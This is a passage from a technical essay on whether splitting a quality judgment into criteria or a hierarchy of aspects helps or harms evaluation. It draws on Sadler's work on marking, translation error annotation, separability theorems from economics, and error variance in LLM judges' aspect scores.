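University teachers who mark essays have a lot of experience scoring work against separate criteria, but many don't seem to reach their grades that way. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) draws on discussions about marking with academics in many fields. Officially, a marker scores each criterion and a formula produces the grade. In practice, Sadler reports, markers judge the whole work while noticing particular strengths and faults, then fill in the criterion scores. If the formula gives a grade they disagree with, many adjust the scores until it gives the one they want.

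Sadler thinks the markers often have good reason. An essay can be brilliant without being outstanding on every listed criterion, or score well on every criterion and still be mediocre. Sometimes the marker can name the missing criterion, but the rules don't allow them to use it because students received a fixed list in advance. Published lists usually have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 for written work without exhausting the possibilities. Criteria also overlap during marking, so the last one a marker reaches may cover little that the earlier ones haven't.

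He concludes that analytic and holistic grading would disagree on many works even if no marker ever made a mistake. He proposes a demanding test for any list of criteria. Nobody should be able to find or invent an outstanding work that is less than excellent on some criterion, or a work that is strong on every criterion but not good. This test is close to the first of the four claims, that the task splits, but it is somewhat stricter because excellence on one aspect cannot make up for an ordinary score on another.

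Sadler's evidence is weaker than his argument, because he gathered it in conversations and did not count how often each problem occurs. Teachers trust their holistic judgments more than the formula, but so do the experts whom formulas outperform in the prediction studies. A missing criterion may also be a fault in a particular list of criteria rather than in splitting the judgment. A marking scheme could let markers add a criterion or include their overall impression as a separate score. Sadler notes that an "overall" criterion counts the other aspects twice, but a fitted aggregator can correct for that by giving those aspects lower weights.

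The prediction studies don't fully settle Sadler's objection either. An applicant's test scores are ready to add up before anyone makes a judgment, but a reader first has to notice what is good about an essay, and a fixed list may direct attention elsewhere. Sadler thinks splitting a judgment into criteria fails for some tasks but works for others, such as when students design a method for solving a class of problems and only its effectiveness, efficiency and robustness matter.

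Because raters may work backwards, as he describes markers doing, a close fit between people's aspect scores and their overall scores is weak evidence that they judge by aspects. A rater might decide that a summary deserves a 4 and then choose aspect scores to match. A formula would recover the 4 from those scores almost perfectly, even though the rater didn't use them to reach it.

### When analysis makes judgment worse

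Breaking a judgment into aspects may also change the judgment. In Wilson and Schooler (1991), *Thinking too much*, 49 college students rated brands of strawberry jam. Students who first analyzed why they felt as they did agreed less with experts' ratings than students who simply rated the jams. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some gave reasons for their preferences, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

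The attribute-rating group more closely resembles an LLM judge with a rubric. The abstract of *Thinking Too Much* explains each effect differently. Giving reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria, perhaps because some reasons are easier to put into words. Rating many attributes makes judgments more moderate, so people distinguish less between the options.

The jam result depends on treating expert ratings as the right answer, but a student who disagrees with the experts may simply like different jam. A follow-up by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) did not depend on experts. Participants chose a poster to take home, and those who had first analyzed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice three weeks later. The paper acknowledges, however, that changing one's attitude after reflection is not harmful in itself, and that the new attitude may even be better informed.

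The army interviews and these experiments used aspects differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Kahneman fixed the six traits in advance and averaged the scores. The students who gave reasons chose their own criteria, and both they and the students who rated attributes made the final choice by intuition. Averaging the attribute ratings might have brought the students who gave them closer to the experts. If so, the harm would come from having people analyze and then combine the results in their heads.

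### Translation with and without the tree

Machine translation offers a more direct test, because researchers have judged translations with a hierarchy, with a single score, and with something in between. The hierarchy is called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator marks each error in a translation, rates its severity, and assigns it to a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and then to a narrower type, such as omission or grammar.

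In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, the 2021 study that HD-Eval cites, Freitag and colleagues had professional translators use MQM to evaluate leading systems from an annual translation competition. Their scheme deducts 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, except that it deducts 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for text too garbled to count as a translation. A translation with one major omission and two minor grammar errors therefore loses 7 points, as does one with a major mistranslation and two minor cases of awkward phrasing. The score depends almost entirely on the number and severity of errors. As in HD-Eval, the tree guides what the judge looks for, but its branches don't produce scores that pass upwards.

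MQM ranked the systems quite differently from the competition's own evaluation, in which crowd workers gave each translation a single score. The professionals using MQM clearly preferred human translations to machine output, a difference that the crowd workers had largely missed. However, the two groups differed in expertise as well as method. When Freitag and colleagues had professionals give single scores, these agreed with MQM better than the crowd's scores did, so some of the improvement must come from using professionals rather than the hierarchy.

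MQM is slow and needs trained annotators. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a protocol without the error categories. Annotators highlight each error, mark it as minor or major, and then score the whole translation from 0 to 100. The team compared this with MQM and with plain overall scoring on English-to-German output from 12 systems and one human translation. They concluded that the protocol matched MQM's quality, was faster and cheaper, and didn't require MQM specialists. The annual competition adopted it as its main human evaluation method in 2024.

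On this evidence, the categories add little to the ranking of systems, though they help a developer see what kind of error to fix. Looking for individual errors does seem to help. This is a form of splitting, but it splits the text into places where something went wrong rather than splitting quality into aspects. The comparison covered only one language pair and changed two things at once, because Error Span Annotation removes the categories and adds an overall score at the end. As in the army interviews, people look at the details first and then make a holistic judgment.

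### How peer reviewers combine criteria

Scientific conferences often ask reviewers to score a paper on several criteria and then make an overall recommendation, without telling them how to combine the scores. Two reviewers may agree that a paper is highly original but has limited experiments, yet one recommends accepting it and the other rejecting it. In *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2021), Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia treat such differences as a major source of inconsistency in peer review, and propose using all the reviewers' scores to learn a single rule for turning criterion scores into an overall recommendation.

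They assume only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall score. That allows both weighted averages and the rule of an editor who forgives one flaw but never two. From the rules that meet this assumption, they choose the one that minimizes the total absolute gap between its predictions and the reviewers' recommendations. Suppose three reviewers give the same criterion scores but recommend 3, 7 and 8 out of 10. For those reviews alone, the best prediction is the median, 7, whereas minimizing squared gaps would give the mean, 6.

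The choice of absolute gaps comes from a proof that, within a broad family of ways to measure the gaps, this is the only one that meets three conditions. The rule must follow the reviewers where they all agree, it must not rank a paper below another that reviewers clearly rated worse, and no reviewer may be able to pull the result towards their own view by misreporting that view. In the example, if the reviewer who recommended 8 claimed 10 instead, the median would stay at 7 but the mean would rise to 6.67.

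Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia applied the method to reviews from a large 2017 AI conference, using the criteria as a flat list. Their approach suggests a complication for the first of the four claims, because each reviewer's recommendations might follow perfectly from that reviewer's criterion scores while no single rule fits all reviewers. The task could then be broken into aspects for each reviewer but not for the group, and a method such as HD-Eval, which learns from averaged human scores, would fit a compromise that may not match how any one rater judges.

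## When can an evaluation be written as a hierarchy at all?

Only some of the rules that Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia allow for combining criterion scores can be written exactly as a hierarchy. Economists worked out what distinguishes these rules decades ago, because household budgets raise the same question. A family might first decide how much to spend on food, then divide that sum between bread and milk without considering the rent. Blackorby, Primont and Russell (1975), in *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation*, review the research on when this two-step procedure gives the right answer. They credit the underlying idea to Sono and, independently, to Wassily Leontief, who published it in *Introduction to a Theory of the Internal Structure of Functional Relationships* (1947).

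To apply these results to evaluation, let V be the overall judgment as a function of the aspect levels. An opinion article with evidence at level a, reasoning at level b and style at level c gets the judgment V(a, b, c). Suppose for now that the judge sees every level without error, so that only the form of V matters.

### When a group can pass up a single score

A group of aspects is *separable* if the judge can rank its possible levels without knowing the levels of the aspects outside it. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives an example of a group that isn't separable. A commuter can't rank a car and a bicycle without knowing how much gasoline she has, because she would rather have the car if she has ten gallons and the bicycle if she has none.

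Bergstrom proves that one score can replace a group of aspects without loss if and only if the group is separable. The score can be the verdict an evaluator would give with the aspects outside the group held at any fixed levels. To score the content of a news summary, for example, an editor could give the overall score she would give if coherence and fluency were both 3. If content is separable, she would rank the contents in the same order whatever the quality of the writing, so this score is all she needs to know about the content. Otherwise, some pair of contents changes order as the writing changes, and any single score gets one of the two orders wrong, as happened with the editor who forgives one flaw but never two.

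The theorem requires the verdict to rise with the group's score. Without that requirement, the theorem would be trivial, because a group's score could simply encode the scores of its aspects. For example, a content score of 24 could stand for 2 on consistency and 4 on relevance, and a later step could recover both scores.

When V is smooth, calculus gives a simpler test. V_a is the rate at which the verdict rises with a, and V_b is the same rate for b. The ratio V_a/V_b is the *trade-off rate*, which is how much b the judge would give up for a small gain in a. Leontief's condition is that the trade-off rate between any two aspects in the group does not depend on any aspect outside the group.

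Filom, Kording and Farhoodi (2020), in *PDE constraints on smooth hierarchical functions computed by neural networks*, derive the condition for three aspects. If a and b affect the verdict V only through a single score f, then V = g(f(a, b), c) for some function g. So V_a = g_f × f_a and V_b = g_f × f_b, where g_f is the rate at which the verdict rises with f. Dividing the first by the second cancels g_f, which means the trade-off rate V_a/V_b equals f_a/f_b and doesn't depend on c. Conversely, they prove that if the trade-off rate doesn't depend on c, and V_a or V_b is not zero, then a suitable f exists, at least for levels close to the ones tested.

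### Three editors with three rules

Suppose three editors each use a different rule to judge opinion articles on evidence (a), reasoning (b) and style (c), all with positive levels. The table gives the trade-off rate for each pair of aspects.

| Rule | a against b | a against c | b against c | Pairs that can pass up one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab + c | b/a | b | a | a and b only |
| a + b + c | 1 | 1 | 1 | every pair |
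| ab + bc + ca | (b + c)/(a + c) | (b + c)/(a + b) | (a + c)/(a + b) | none |

This editor scores articles as **ab + c**, where a is evidence, b is reasoning and c is style. The editor thinks evidence and reasoning are each worth little without the other, while good style is a separate bonus. The trade-off rate between evidence and reasoning is b/a, which doesn't depend on style, so the two can form a group called "argument" with the score ab. No other pair can be grouped this way. Take one article with 2 for reasoning and 4 for style, and another with 4 for reasoning and 1 for style. If both have 1 for evidence, the first wins 6 to 5. If both have 5 for evidence, the first loses 14 to 21. A single combined score for reasoning and style couldn't produce both rankings.

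With the rule **a + b + c**, every trade-off rate is 1, so any two aspects can form a group. The editor could combine evidence and reasoning first, or reasoning and style, or skip the grouping. All of these reproduce her verdicts exactly, so the verdicts give no reason to prefer one hierarchy over another. Some rules that don't look like sums also allow every grouping. The product abc does, because its logarithm is a sum and ranks the articles in the same order.

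**ab + bc + ca.** For this editor, each quality makes the other two count for more. Suppose a balanced article has 3 for both evidence and reasoning, and a lopsided one has 1 for evidence and 8 for reasoning. The balanced article scores higher when style is close to 0, by about 9 to 8, but lower when style is 3, by 27 to 35. The reason is clearer if the rule is written as ab + c(a + b). When style is poor, the score depends mostly on the product of evidence and reasoning, which favors balance. As style improves, their sum matters more, and the lopsided article has the larger sum. The rule treats all three aspects alike, so the other two pairs fail in the same way, which leaves only the flat list.

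Filom and colleagues give another rule of this kind, abc + a + b + c. Under both rules, more of any quality raises the score, and good qualities reinforce each other. Many readers would accept this as a description of good writing.

Averaging several people's scores can also remove a hierarchy. Suppose one editor uses ab + c, another bc + a, and a third ca + b. Each rule has exactly one grouping. Their average is one third of ab + bc + ca + a + b + c, for which the trade-off rate between evidence and reasoning is (b + c + 1)/(a + c + 1). This rate depends on style, so evidence and reasoning can't be grouped. By symmetry, neither can the other two pairs, so the average has no grouping. The target in SummEval and many similar datasets is such an average, so it might lack a hierarchy even if every rater uses one.

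### Why separable groups form a tree

A rule with many aspects could have many separable groups, and these might cut across each other in ways that no single tree could show. W. M. Gorman proved a theorem in *The Structure of Utility Functions* (1968) that largely rules this out. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, restates it, using the term "preferential independence" for separability. Two groups *overlap* if they share at least one aspect and neither contains the other. If two overlapping groups are both separable, then so are:

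- all their aspects taken together;
- the aspects they share;
- what remains of each group after removing the shared aspects;
- those two remainders taken together.

Suppose evidence and reasoning form a separable group, and so do reasoning and style. By the theorem, evidence and style must form one too. Every group of these three aspects is then separable, so a theorem by Gerard Debreu applies. As Bergstrom states it, if at least three aspects matter to the verdict and every group of them is separable, some rescaling of the aspects turns the rule into a sum. The two overlapping groups are therefore enough to make evidence, reasoning and style additive, which means a hierarchy can group them in any way.

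This gives a tree made up of the separable groups that don't partly overlap any other separable group. Any two of these groups are either nested or completely apart, so they can be drawn as a tree. At each branching point, either the branches add up after rescaling and every combination of them is separable, or the only separable combinations are the single branches and the whole. With only two branches, this difference disappears. A tree can contain both kinds of branching point. For example, if V = (ab + bc + ca) + d + e, the top level is a sum of three branches, and one of those branches contains three aspects with no further grouping.

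Combinatorics, the mathematics of finite structures, has a parallel result. Mathematicians call a family of sets *partitive* if it contains the whole set and every one-element set, and is closed under the operations in Gorman's theorem. *({\alpha}, {\beta})-Modules in Graphs* (2021) states that every partitive family has a unique tree whose nodes are all either "complete" or "prime", corresponding to the two kinds of branching. *A survey on algorithmic aspects of modular decomposition* (2009) notes that a partitive family may have exponentially many members, while the size of its tree grows only in proportion to the number of elements. For a sum of 25 aspects, one node represents more than 33 million separable groups.

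The best-known application is to graphs, which are networks of points and links. A module in a graph is a set of points such that each outside point links either to all of them or to none. Modules behave like separable groups, and every graph has a unique tree of them. *Decomposition of multiattribute expected-utility functions* makes the connection to judgments explicit. Using a related form of independence, it shows that one "composition tree" can represent all the independent groups, and notes that the tree often matches a natural hierarchy of the attributes.

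Keeney suggests arranging attributes in a grid, with time periods as columns and features such as cost and pollution as rows. A research report could have a similar grid, with its sections as columns and aspects such as accuracy and clarity as rows. One person might judge each section and then combine those judgments, while another might judge each aspect across the whole report and then combine those. Every row overlaps every column, so if both procedures are lossless, Gorman's theorem implies that the whole grid is additive. In that case, neither hierarchy describes the task better than the other. If the grid is not additive, at least one of the procedures loses information.

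*On functions computed on trees* (Farhoodi, Filom and colleagues, 2019) extends the trade-off test to larger trees in which every node combines two inputs. Any three aspects in such a tree include two that share a branch without the third, and the paper proves that a rule fits the tree only if Leontief's condition holds for every such set of three. For sufficiently smooth rules, these conditions also guarantee that the rule fits the tree near a given point, as long as the verdict there responds to at least one of any two aspects that meet at the same node. A tree with four aspects has four conditions and a tree with 25 has 2,300, though the paper shows that about 276 of those are usually enough. Showing that a large tree is lossless therefore takes much more than a few plausible groupings.

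### Conditions that text evaluation may not meet

Keeney's version of the theorem assumes that each aspect varies over a continuous range, that V is continuous, and that every combination of levels is possible. The last assumption is doubtful for some texts. A summary can be consistent without being fluent, as the stuttering summary was. But a summary too garbled to read can't also be highly coherent, so there may be no summaries with that combination of levels to compare.

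Each single aspect must also be separable on its own to be a leaf of the tree. An aspect like length is a problem because a longer summary may be better when the extra sentences are relevant and worse when they aren't, so lengths can't be ranked independently of relevance.

Each aspect must also affect the evaluation whatever the levels of the others. *Closure Properties of Independence Concepts for Continuous Utilities* finds that two overlapping groups can combine into a larger separable group without this condition, but that the remainders need it. An editor whose verdict is the lowest of three scores, for evidence, reasoning and style, violates the condition, because better evidence changes nothing when style scores lowest. Her rule still fits a tree, because she can take the lower of evidence and reasoning, and then the lower of that and style. But evidence and reasoning are separable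 as a group only in a weaker sense, since some improvements in them leave the verdict unchanged. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) constructs examples in which groups are separable only in a weaker sense of this kind and Gorman's theorem fails.

Rubrics made of yes-or-no items break the continuity assumption. Sertel (1971), in *Order, Topology and Preference*, argues that Gorman's results need only "connected" ranges, meaning roughly that the levels have no gaps, but yes and no have a gap between them. The theorem can then fail even when every item matters. Imagine a rubric for customer-service replies with three items: the reply answers the question (A), is polite (B), and cites the company's policy (C). A manager ranks the possible replies from worst to best as follows:

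none, B, C, A, A and B, B and C, A and C, all three.

Satisfying another item always improves the reply. A is worth more than B whether or not C holds, so A and B form a separable group. C is worth more than B whether or not A holds, so B and C form one too. A and C don't, because a reply that satisfies A but not C beats one that satisfies C but not A when both fail B, and loses to it when both satisfy B. The manager's ranking therefore fits two different hierarchies exactly, yet no sum of item weights can reproduce it. With continuous aspects, any ranking that fit both hierarchies could be written as a sum of one term per aspect. Sertel shows that part of the theorem holds without continuity, namely that the aspects shared by two separable groups are always separable.

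With yes-or-no items, it also matters whether a group outputs a verdict or a count. Suppose the rule is "accept the reply if at least two of the three items hold", and two of the items, A and B, are grouped. The rule fits this hierarchy if the group outputs the number of items satisfied. A yes or no is not enough, because the next step has to distinguish three cases: neither holds, one holds, or both hold.

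Farhoodi and colleagues count how many accept-or-reject rules fit a tree in which every node combines two inputs and outputs yes or no. With n items, one tree covers (2 × 6ⁿ + 8)/5 of the 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules. That is 520 of 65,536 rules for four items, and 3,112 of about 4.3 billion for five. All 105 possible trees for five items together cover fewer than one rule in 10,000. However, most of the 4.3 billion are rules nobody would use, such as accepting a reply only if an odd number of items hold. The count shows that it is a strong claim to say a rubric fits a tree, but it doesn't measure how often sensible rubrics do.

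### Looser kinds of hierarchy

Whether a rule has a hierarchy depends on which aspects we start from. The editor's rule, ab + bc + ca, has none when the aspects are evidence (a), reasoning (b) and style (c). But suppose a judge replaces the scores for evidence and reasoning with their average level, u = (a + b)/2, and their imbalance, v = (a − b)/2. The same rule becomes u² + 2uc − v². Now the trade-off rate between average level and style is (u + c)/u, which doesn't depend on the imbalance, so those two aspects form a group. No other pair does, so the rule now has exactly one grouping, even though its verdicts are the same. This matters for methods like HD-Eval, where a language model generates most of the aspects.

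A group can also send more than one number up the hierarchy. For ab + bc + ca, evidence and reasoning could send up their product and their sum, and the verdict is then the product plus style times the sum. *Finite-Degree Utility Independence* develops this idea for preferences over gambles. It classifies a group by the smallest number n of products needed to write V as f₁g₁ + … + fₙgₙ plus a remainder. Each g depends only on the group, while each f and the remainder depend only on the other aspects. In the example above, n is 2 for evidence and reasoning.

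Summarizing a group with two numbers saves nothing if the group has only two aspects, but it can if the group has more. Suppose the editor who forgives one flaw scores ten aspects of content and ten of writing. Her verdict is the second-lowest of the 20 scores. If each group passes up its two lowest scores, the second-lowest of those four is her verdict. This hierarchy reproduces her rule exactly, although one that passes up only one score per group fails completely.

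An aspect could instead appear in several branches. The rule ab + bc + ca, for example, is a sum of three pair scores, with each aspect in two of the pairs. Engel and Wellman (2008) describe additive decompositions over overlapping groups as powerful, and consider hierarchical ones less convenient. But if aspects can appear in any branch, every continuous rule can be written as a hierarchy. Farhoodi and colleagues cite the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which states that any continuous function of n variables can be built from functions of one variable and addition. For three aspects, the construction has seven branches, each using all three aspects. Such a tree reproduces the verdicts, but its branches need not match anything a reader would recognize as a part of quality.

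### When nearly separable is good enough

An evaluation can be useful without being lossless. The economist Herbert Simon used the term *near-decomposability* for systems whose parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. He was studying how organizations and natural systems behave over time, but the idea also applies to judgments. If the trade-off between evidence and reasoning shifts only slightly with style, a single score combining the two will put nearly all articles in the right order. The remaining mistakes may be smaller than the judge's own errors.

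Coarse scales can hide an interaction entirely. Suppose the editor with the rule ab + bc + ca gives each aspect a whole number from 1 to 5. There are 15 different combinations of evidence and reasoning scores, ignoring which is which. Their order is the same at every level of style, apart from one tie when style is 1. The single score ab + 2(a + b) gives that order, so on this scale the rule fits a hierarchy, in the weaker sense that allows ties. On a ten-point scale it doesn't. Evidence and reasoning scores of 3 and 5 give a higher total than scores of 1 and 10 when style is 1 (23 to 21), but a lower total when style is 2 (31 to 32).

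Many judges, including the SummEval raters, use five-point scales, so a rule that cannot in theory be written as a hierarchy may cause few problems in practice. But this depends on the rule. The editor who forgives one flaw also uses a five-point scale, and the reversals in her verdicts are a full point each.

### What "always" can mean

If the aspects are fixed in advance, some tasks have no hierarchy, such as one scored by ab + bc + ca. Counting a flat list as a one-level tree would make it true that every task has a hierarchy, but the claim would no longer be about grouping.

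If the designer may choose any aspects, the claim is trivially true, because one aspect could be "overall quality" and the rest of the tree would be unnecessary. The same problem arises if a group may pass an unlimited number of values up the tree, or if aspects may appear in every branch. A useful version of the claim must restrict all three choices, and presumably also require that judges can score the chosen aspects well. None of the theorems covers this last requirement, which depends on the judges as well as on V.

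The theorems also give limited help in finding an optimal hierarchy. When V is a sum, one hierarchy can be better than another, or than a flat list, only if it leads judges to make smaller errors in scoring the aspects or fewer errors in combining them.

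## When does splitting a judgment reduce error?

Judges score aspects imperfectly, so even a hierarchy that fits the target rule exactly can be less accurate than one overall score. Each extra judgment adds a source of error, but combining several scores lets some errors cancel.

Decision analysts studied this trade-off long before LLM judges existed. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) derives the random error of a probability estimate assembled from parts and compares it with the error of a direct estimate. *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility* (Ravinder and Kleinmuntz, 1991) examines when weighted sums of aspect scores are more consistent than holistic judgments.

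### Where the error comes from

Suppose an editor's verdict on a news summary is 0.4 × consistency + 0.3 × relevance + 0.2 × coherence + 0.1 × fluency. A summary with true levels of 2, 4, 3 and 5 deserves 3.1. An LLM judge has a rubric that leaves out fluency and weights the other three aspects equally. It scores them 3, 4 and 3, for an overall score of 3.33. The error of 0.23 has three parts:

- Noise in the aspect scores: the judge overrated consistency by one point, which adds 0.33.
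- Wrong weights: using equal weights in place of the editor's adds 0.40.
- Missing aspects: leaving out fluency subtracts 0.50.

The last two nearly cancel because fluency's weight went to the other aspects. If the summary read badly, with a fluency of 1, leaving fluency out would subtract only 0.10, so the two wouldn't cancel and the total error would be 0.63.

Repeated scoring can reduce noise, but it can't correct the weights or supply a missing aspect. The weights may be uncertain because someone has to estimate them, so *Decomposition, interdependence and precision in multiattribute utility measurements* (1997) treats them as random quantities. Dawes's results suggest that moderately wrong weights often do little harm to a ranking. A missing aspect can do more harm, especially if the listed aspects don't correlate with it.

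### Why extra aspects help less when errors are shared

Consider a plain average of m aspect scores. Suppose the noise in each score has variance s², and the noise in any two scores has correlation r. The variance of their sum is ms² from the scores themselves plus m(m − 1)rs² from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the noise variance of the average:

s²(1 + (m − 1)r)/m

When r is 0, the noise variance is s²/m, so doubling the number of aspects halves it. When r is 1, every score contains the same error, so averaging doesn't reduce it. When r is between 0 and 1, the noise variance falls towards rs² as m grows but never reaches it. The table shows the result for s² = 1.

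| Number of aspects | r = 0 | r = 0.264 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

The middle column uses r = 0.264, the average correlation that *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found between LLM judges' scores on different aspects of an essay, after removing the effects of the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity. At that correlation, 20 aspects reduce noise only as much as 3.3 independent ones would, and no number of aspects could do better than 3.8 independent ones. These diminishing returns may be why HD-Eval's third layer barely helped on SummEval. That layer increased the number of aspects from 16 to 25, which at r = 0.264 lowers the noise variance from 0.31 to 0.29.

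The formula measures noise in points on the scale, but a ranking depends on the size of the noise relative to the real differences between outputs. If a judge moved every score halfway towards the middle of the scale, the noise variance would fall by three-quarters, but the ranking would stay the same.

### When one overall score wins

The average squared error of a score is its noise variance plus its squared bias. Let B be the bias that wrong weights and missing aspects leave in the decomposed score. For simplicity, suppose the holistic score has no bias and a noise variance of h². Holistic scoring is then more accurate when

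B² > h² − s²(1 + (m − 1)r)/m

Suppose a holistic score is exactly as noisy as a score on one aspect, so h² = s² = 1. With four aspects and r = 0.264, holistic scoring has less error once the bias from splitting exceeds 0.74 points. With 20 aspects, the limit is 0.84, so the 16 extra aspects raise it by only a tenth of a point. If they add more bias than that, for example because the judge misunderstands some of them, they make the result worse.

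The comparison also depends heavily on h². If a holistic score has half the noise variance of an aspect score, the limits fall to 0.23 points for four aspects and 0.45 for 20. If h² is below 0.264, holistic scoring beats any number of aspects, even when the weights are perfect and nothing is missing. The usual argument for splitting is that broad questions are harder to answer consistently than narrow ones, which would instead make h² larger than s².

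### What happened when people split their estimates

Ravinder (1992), in *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, had two groups evaluate the same kinds of options twice, each time both holistically and with a weighted sum. One group used three attributes and the other used five. In both groups, the weighted sum had significantly less random error than the holistic evaluation. The number of attributes made no significant difference. Going from three to five should cut the noise variance of an average by 40% if the errors are independent, but by only 19% if the correlation between them is 0.264, and the smaller reduction would be harder to detect.

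*Effects of decomposition level on the intrarater reliability of multiattribute alternative evaluation* (1992), a Virginia Tech dissertation, tested four levels of detail, from one overall rating to ratings on 12 specific attributes. Participants rated six hypothetical jobs and repeated the task two weeks later. As the detail increased, the average gap between a job's two scores shrank, quickly at first and then more slowly. But the correlation between the two sessions did not change significantly, so there was no clear evidence that people ranked the jobs more consistently. The gap may have shrunk only because averaging many ratings pulled the scores towards the middle of the scale. Each correlation was also imprecise because it was based on only six jobs.

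These experiments measured consistency, but consistent judgments can still be wrong. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* also measured accuracy. In two experiments, graduate business students estimated probabilities for 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event. For example, a student might give the related event a 60% chance of being true, and the answer "yes" a 90% chance if the event is true and a 30% chance if it isn't. The overall probability of "yes" is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%. Estimates built up this way were more reliable and more accurate than the direct ones.

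The same arithmetic shows when the method could increase error. A small error in the 90% changes the answer by 0.6 times as much, an error in the 30% by 0.4 times, and an error in the 60% by 0.6 times (the difference between 90% and 30%). If the three errors are independent and each is as large as the error in a direct estimate, the result has 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.88 times the variance of the direct estimate. If the related event nearly settles the question, so that the 90% and 30% become 99% and 1%, the variance rises to 1.48 times that of the direct estimate, unless people estimate those near-certainties more precisely. The answer then depends mostly on the student's estimate of the related event, which is also hard to make, and the other two estimates add their own errors.

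Splitting is riskier when the parts are multiplied. A librarian could estimate how many pages a library lends each year by multiplying the number of members, loans per member and pages per book. Because small percentage errors add up when numbers are multiplied, the percentage error in the product has three times the variance of the error in each part, if the three errors are independent and equally large. Splitting helps only if a direct guess would have a larger error than that. Similarly, in an evaluation rule such as ab + c, an error of one point in evidence (a) changes the verdict by five points if reasoning (b) is at level 5.

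### Halo in people and LLM judges

Chehbouni and colleagues warn that LLM judges often conflate different aspects, such as fluency and relevance. The halo effect may also cause the errors in different aspect scores to be correlated. But a high correlation between aspect scores doesn't prove a halo effect, since good writers tend to do several things well.

Sunkavalli tried to separate the two in an audit of 12 LLM judges, including models from the Claude, Llama, Nova and Qwen families. The judges scored 977 Portuguese essays on the five competencies of Brazil's national school-leaving exam, ENEM, and 1,400 English essays from the ASAP collection. Each judge scored every essay at least three times, except one that became unavailable before the English essays were scored. A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty.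 Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between different competencies in the part of the score that the statistical model didn't predict.

On the Portuguese essays, halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. The audit is a preprint by a single independent researcher, Sunkavalli, who fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, though no outside party certified the date they were fixed.

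The planned comparison suggested that LLM judges showed at least as much halo as trained human raters. However, the LLMs had scored Portuguese essays and the humans had scored English ones, using different rubrics. When Sunkavalli had 11 of the LLM judges score two sets of English essays on the same traits as the human raters, the LLMs showed less halo than the humans.

| English essays | LLM judges, range | LLM judges, median | The two human raters |
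|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No LLM judge showed more halo than the more affected human rater on either set, so there is no credible evidence that LLM judges have more halo than trained people. Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing the original result and considers the question unresolved.

The check also showed that the measure depends on which raters the statistical model includes. The same human raters had halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only people, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the LLM judges. The leftover correlation can also contain more than random error, such as a judge's lasting disagreement with others about an essay. The value of 0.264 therefore illustrates the variance formula, but it is not a known property of LLM judges.

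Asking about each aspect separately seems to help. When six cheaper judges rescored 125 essays with a separate call for each competency, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six judges. By the formula, this would reduce the noise variance of a 20-aspect average from 0.34 to 0.20. This test was also exploratory, and lower halo doesn't guarantee better scores, since a judge that answered at random would have no halo. HD-Eval already used a separate prompt for each aspect, though naming the parent aspect in each prompt might bring back some of the shared impression.

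### Errors that averaging leaves in place

If scoring 20 aspects takes 20 calls, the fair comparison is with the average of 20 holistic scores from one judge. The audit allows a rough estimate of how much this averaging helps. For total scores on the Portuguese essays, the variance from a judge's lasting disagreements with the rest of the panel about particular essays was 3,471, and the variance between repeated calls was 1,877. Averaging 20 calls reduces only the second, so about two-thirds of the combined variance would remain. The true benefit may be smaller, because this estimate ignores any mistakes that all the judges share.

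Asking different questions can reduce error more than repeating one, but only if the answers have different errors. A judge's severity is likely to bias all its answers. In Sunkavalli's audit, the harshest judge scored essays 189 points below the human reference on a 1,000-point scale, and the most lenient scored them 30 points above it. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant shift affects neither correlation nor ranking. It does affect which essays pass. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge wrongly failed 56% of the essays in the sample. Adjusting its scores using 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then wrongly passed.

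Splitting a judgment can change how severely judges score. When judges gave the Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five competency scores, some became harsher and others more lenient, by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. An adjustment for severity that works for one format may therefore be wrong for another.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) wrote short science answers that contained some of the ten points on a checklist, so the right decisions were known. Zhu often replaced a missing point with a similar but irrelevant claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided whether each point was present. It was wrong on only 4.7% of its decisions, but nearly all of those errors came from accepting missing points, which it did 10.4% of the time. It rejected 0.1% of the points that were present.

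A longer checklist wouldn't remove this bias. An answer that lacks eight of the ten points scores about 0.8 too high on average, while one that lacks two scores 0.2 too high, so the scores understate the difference between weak and strong answers. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those five would probably help more than adding new ones.

### Do aspect scores explain the judge's own verdict?

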